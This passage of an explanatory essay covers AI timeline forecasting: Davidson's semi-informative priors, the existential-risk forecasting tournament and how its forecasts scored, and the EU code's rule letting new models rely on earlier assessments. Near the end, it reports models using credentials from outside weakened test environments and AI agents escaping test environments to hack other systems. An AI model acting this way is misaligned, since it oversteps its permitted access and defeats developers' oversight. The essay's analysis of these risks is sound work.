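Davidson considered the first row the most relevant, but it relies on a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he lowered his cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thought them the least like AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and favoured a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gives a forecast between 1.5% and 9%.

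The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the calculation so far, Davidson counts each calendar year as one attempt, however many people are working on the problem. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years AI researchers had worked. He assumed that the total work done grows by about 4.3% a year in a typical field but had grown by 11% a year in AI. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 past years then count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, so the forecast becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

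He then counted increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. That computing power was growing even faster, so this method counts still more attempts in the years before 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
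| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, removes most of the failures and raises the estimate. Davidson combined these methods, allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and reached an overall figure of about 8%. He thought that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

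A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a forum summary of the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson partly avoids this problem by basing the starting chance on how likely success is over several decades, so counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference. But the central estimate still changes almost fourfold depending on whether trials are defined by years, researchers or computing power, and past cases don't show which is right.

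### What six more years did to the method

If AGI has not been developed by the end of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year rule adds six more failures and gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6%, of AGI from 2027 to 2036. A forecaster who followed this rule would probably be less worried about those years than someone who knew about the progress since 2021.

Davidson himself listed as a limitation that his method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Since then, the evidence it leaves out has mostly suggested that those forecasts were too low.

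Some of his inputs also went out of date quickly. In his cautious case, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

Forecasters now have measurements that didn't exist in 2021. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, explains in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it bases its model partly on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The model predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Unlike a count of failures, such a model can respond to progress. But it depends on the trend continuing and on coding tests predicting performance in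 real work, and it has a much shorter record than Davidson's 64 years.

### A tournament on the end of the world

In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's estimates.

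One participant recalled that many superforecasters saw the recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That was a base-rate argument, based in 2022 on decades of cases, but the experts gave more weight to what had changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up in which 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general, but the reasons for it are informative.

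Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other animals after humans arrived. The sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

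A forecaster who can't decide between the two comparisons might take a weighted average of them. If the concerned group's view gets a weight of only 10%, the combined risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or 2.1%, which is more than 17 times the sceptics' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the concerned group's estimate, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to it, which the forecaster can't get from any record of past cases.

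### Scoring the forecasters

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They included four benchmarks of AI progress. Three of these were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been 2035. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

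| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four outcomes are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this one surprise explains most of them. Treated as one piece of evidence, the outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, Bayes' rule would let us multiply the ratios in the last column, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

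The belief that the world changes slowly led to better forecasts on other subjects. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were also closer to the actual price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

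The institute found no clear link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The AI results are a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves, but they don't show who is right about extinction, because someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge what a very capable system would do.

### Where forecasters stood in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025, AI's test results were still better than most of them had expected.

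The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the panel directly which past technologies AI would resemble by 2040.

| AI's effect on society by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Comparable to agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts consider electricity the most likely comparison, but they also give a 35% chance that AI will prove more important than electricity. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters had raised theirs by more. On coding, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

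The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if so, they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 20% chance of agreement by 2039. The panel's definition of AGI differs from Davidson's, but the figure is several times higher than his calendar-year rule would give.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put this risk by 2100 at 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on which kind of technology AI becomes.

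### When one model vouches for another

Regulators face a smaller version of the same problem whenever a company releases a new AI model that resembles an earlier one. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks developers to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. But if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a given risk, the developer can skip part of the work, including evaluation by outside experts.

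The earlier model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment with acceptable results. The developer must also know enough about how that model works and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions.

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
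- It scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant quick tests of ability, apart from small gains that don't increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

If the earlier model later loses its status as safe, the developer must either find another model for comparison or complete the full assessment.

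There is a good case for this arrangement, because companies release many versions of their models, and some are smaller and cheaper copies of one they have already assessed. Repeating every test would take skilled evaluators away from models that are new in important ways. The conditions are also stricter in some respects than those for 510(k) clearance of medical devices. A clearly more capable model doesn't qualify, and the model used for comparison must have had a full assessment, which seems to prevent a long chain of models that each rely on the one before. The exception is a model sold before July 2025, which can serve as the standard without that assessment, much as untested devices from before 1976 did.

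The main worry is that versions can differ in ways that the quick tests miss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The newer version behaved better, but a twelvefold change could also be for the worse, and a test of ability alone wouldn't reveal it. The code does cover tendencies, but only differences that the developer knows of.

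Chance can also hide a real improvement in a dangerous ability. Suppose the old model can answer 60% of all questions of some kind and the new one 65%. If each takes a separate test of 200 questions, the new model will score no higher about 15% of the time. Allowing a margin of error makes missing the improvement more likely, while using several tests makes it less likely.

Developers could test how well an older model's assessment predicts the results of a similar newer model, as toxicologists do for read-across, which estimates a chemical's toxicity from data on similar chemicals. They could take pairs of fully assessed models, predict the newer model's results from the older one's, and publish the errors. Regulators would then know how similar two models have to be before they can rely on the assessment of one to judge the other.

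### Evidence that AI is no ordinary technology

An observation can show that AI is no longer an ordinary technology only if it would be surprising for an ordinary technology. Impressive test scores don't show this, since electric motors also outperformed people at many tasks. Slow economic effects don't show which comparison is right either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range. That rules out an economy already doubling every few months, but both the electricity comparison and its rivals allow for a slow start.

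AI's contribution to its own development is more informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The most likely reason was that AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although a month later its chief said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains. Such help is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Progress that kept accelerating without more researchers or more computing power would be much harder to reconcile with the history of ordinary technologies.

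The clearest difference so far between AI and a technology like the electric motor is in how well people can control it. In the 2023 follow-up, sceptics said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. For the comparison with a more capable species to hold, AI systems would have to be able to defeat a determined effort to stop them, and these incidents do not show that they could.

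The best comparison therefore depends on the question, as Bartha's account of analogy would suggest. Electricity remains a reasonable guide to how quickly hospitals and factories will reorganise around AI, because that depends mostly on people. It is a poor guide to whether AI agents will stay within the limits their developers set, because electricity posed no similar problem. For that question, the records of earlier AI agents are more relevant than those of any older technology, though they cover only a few years and less capable systems.
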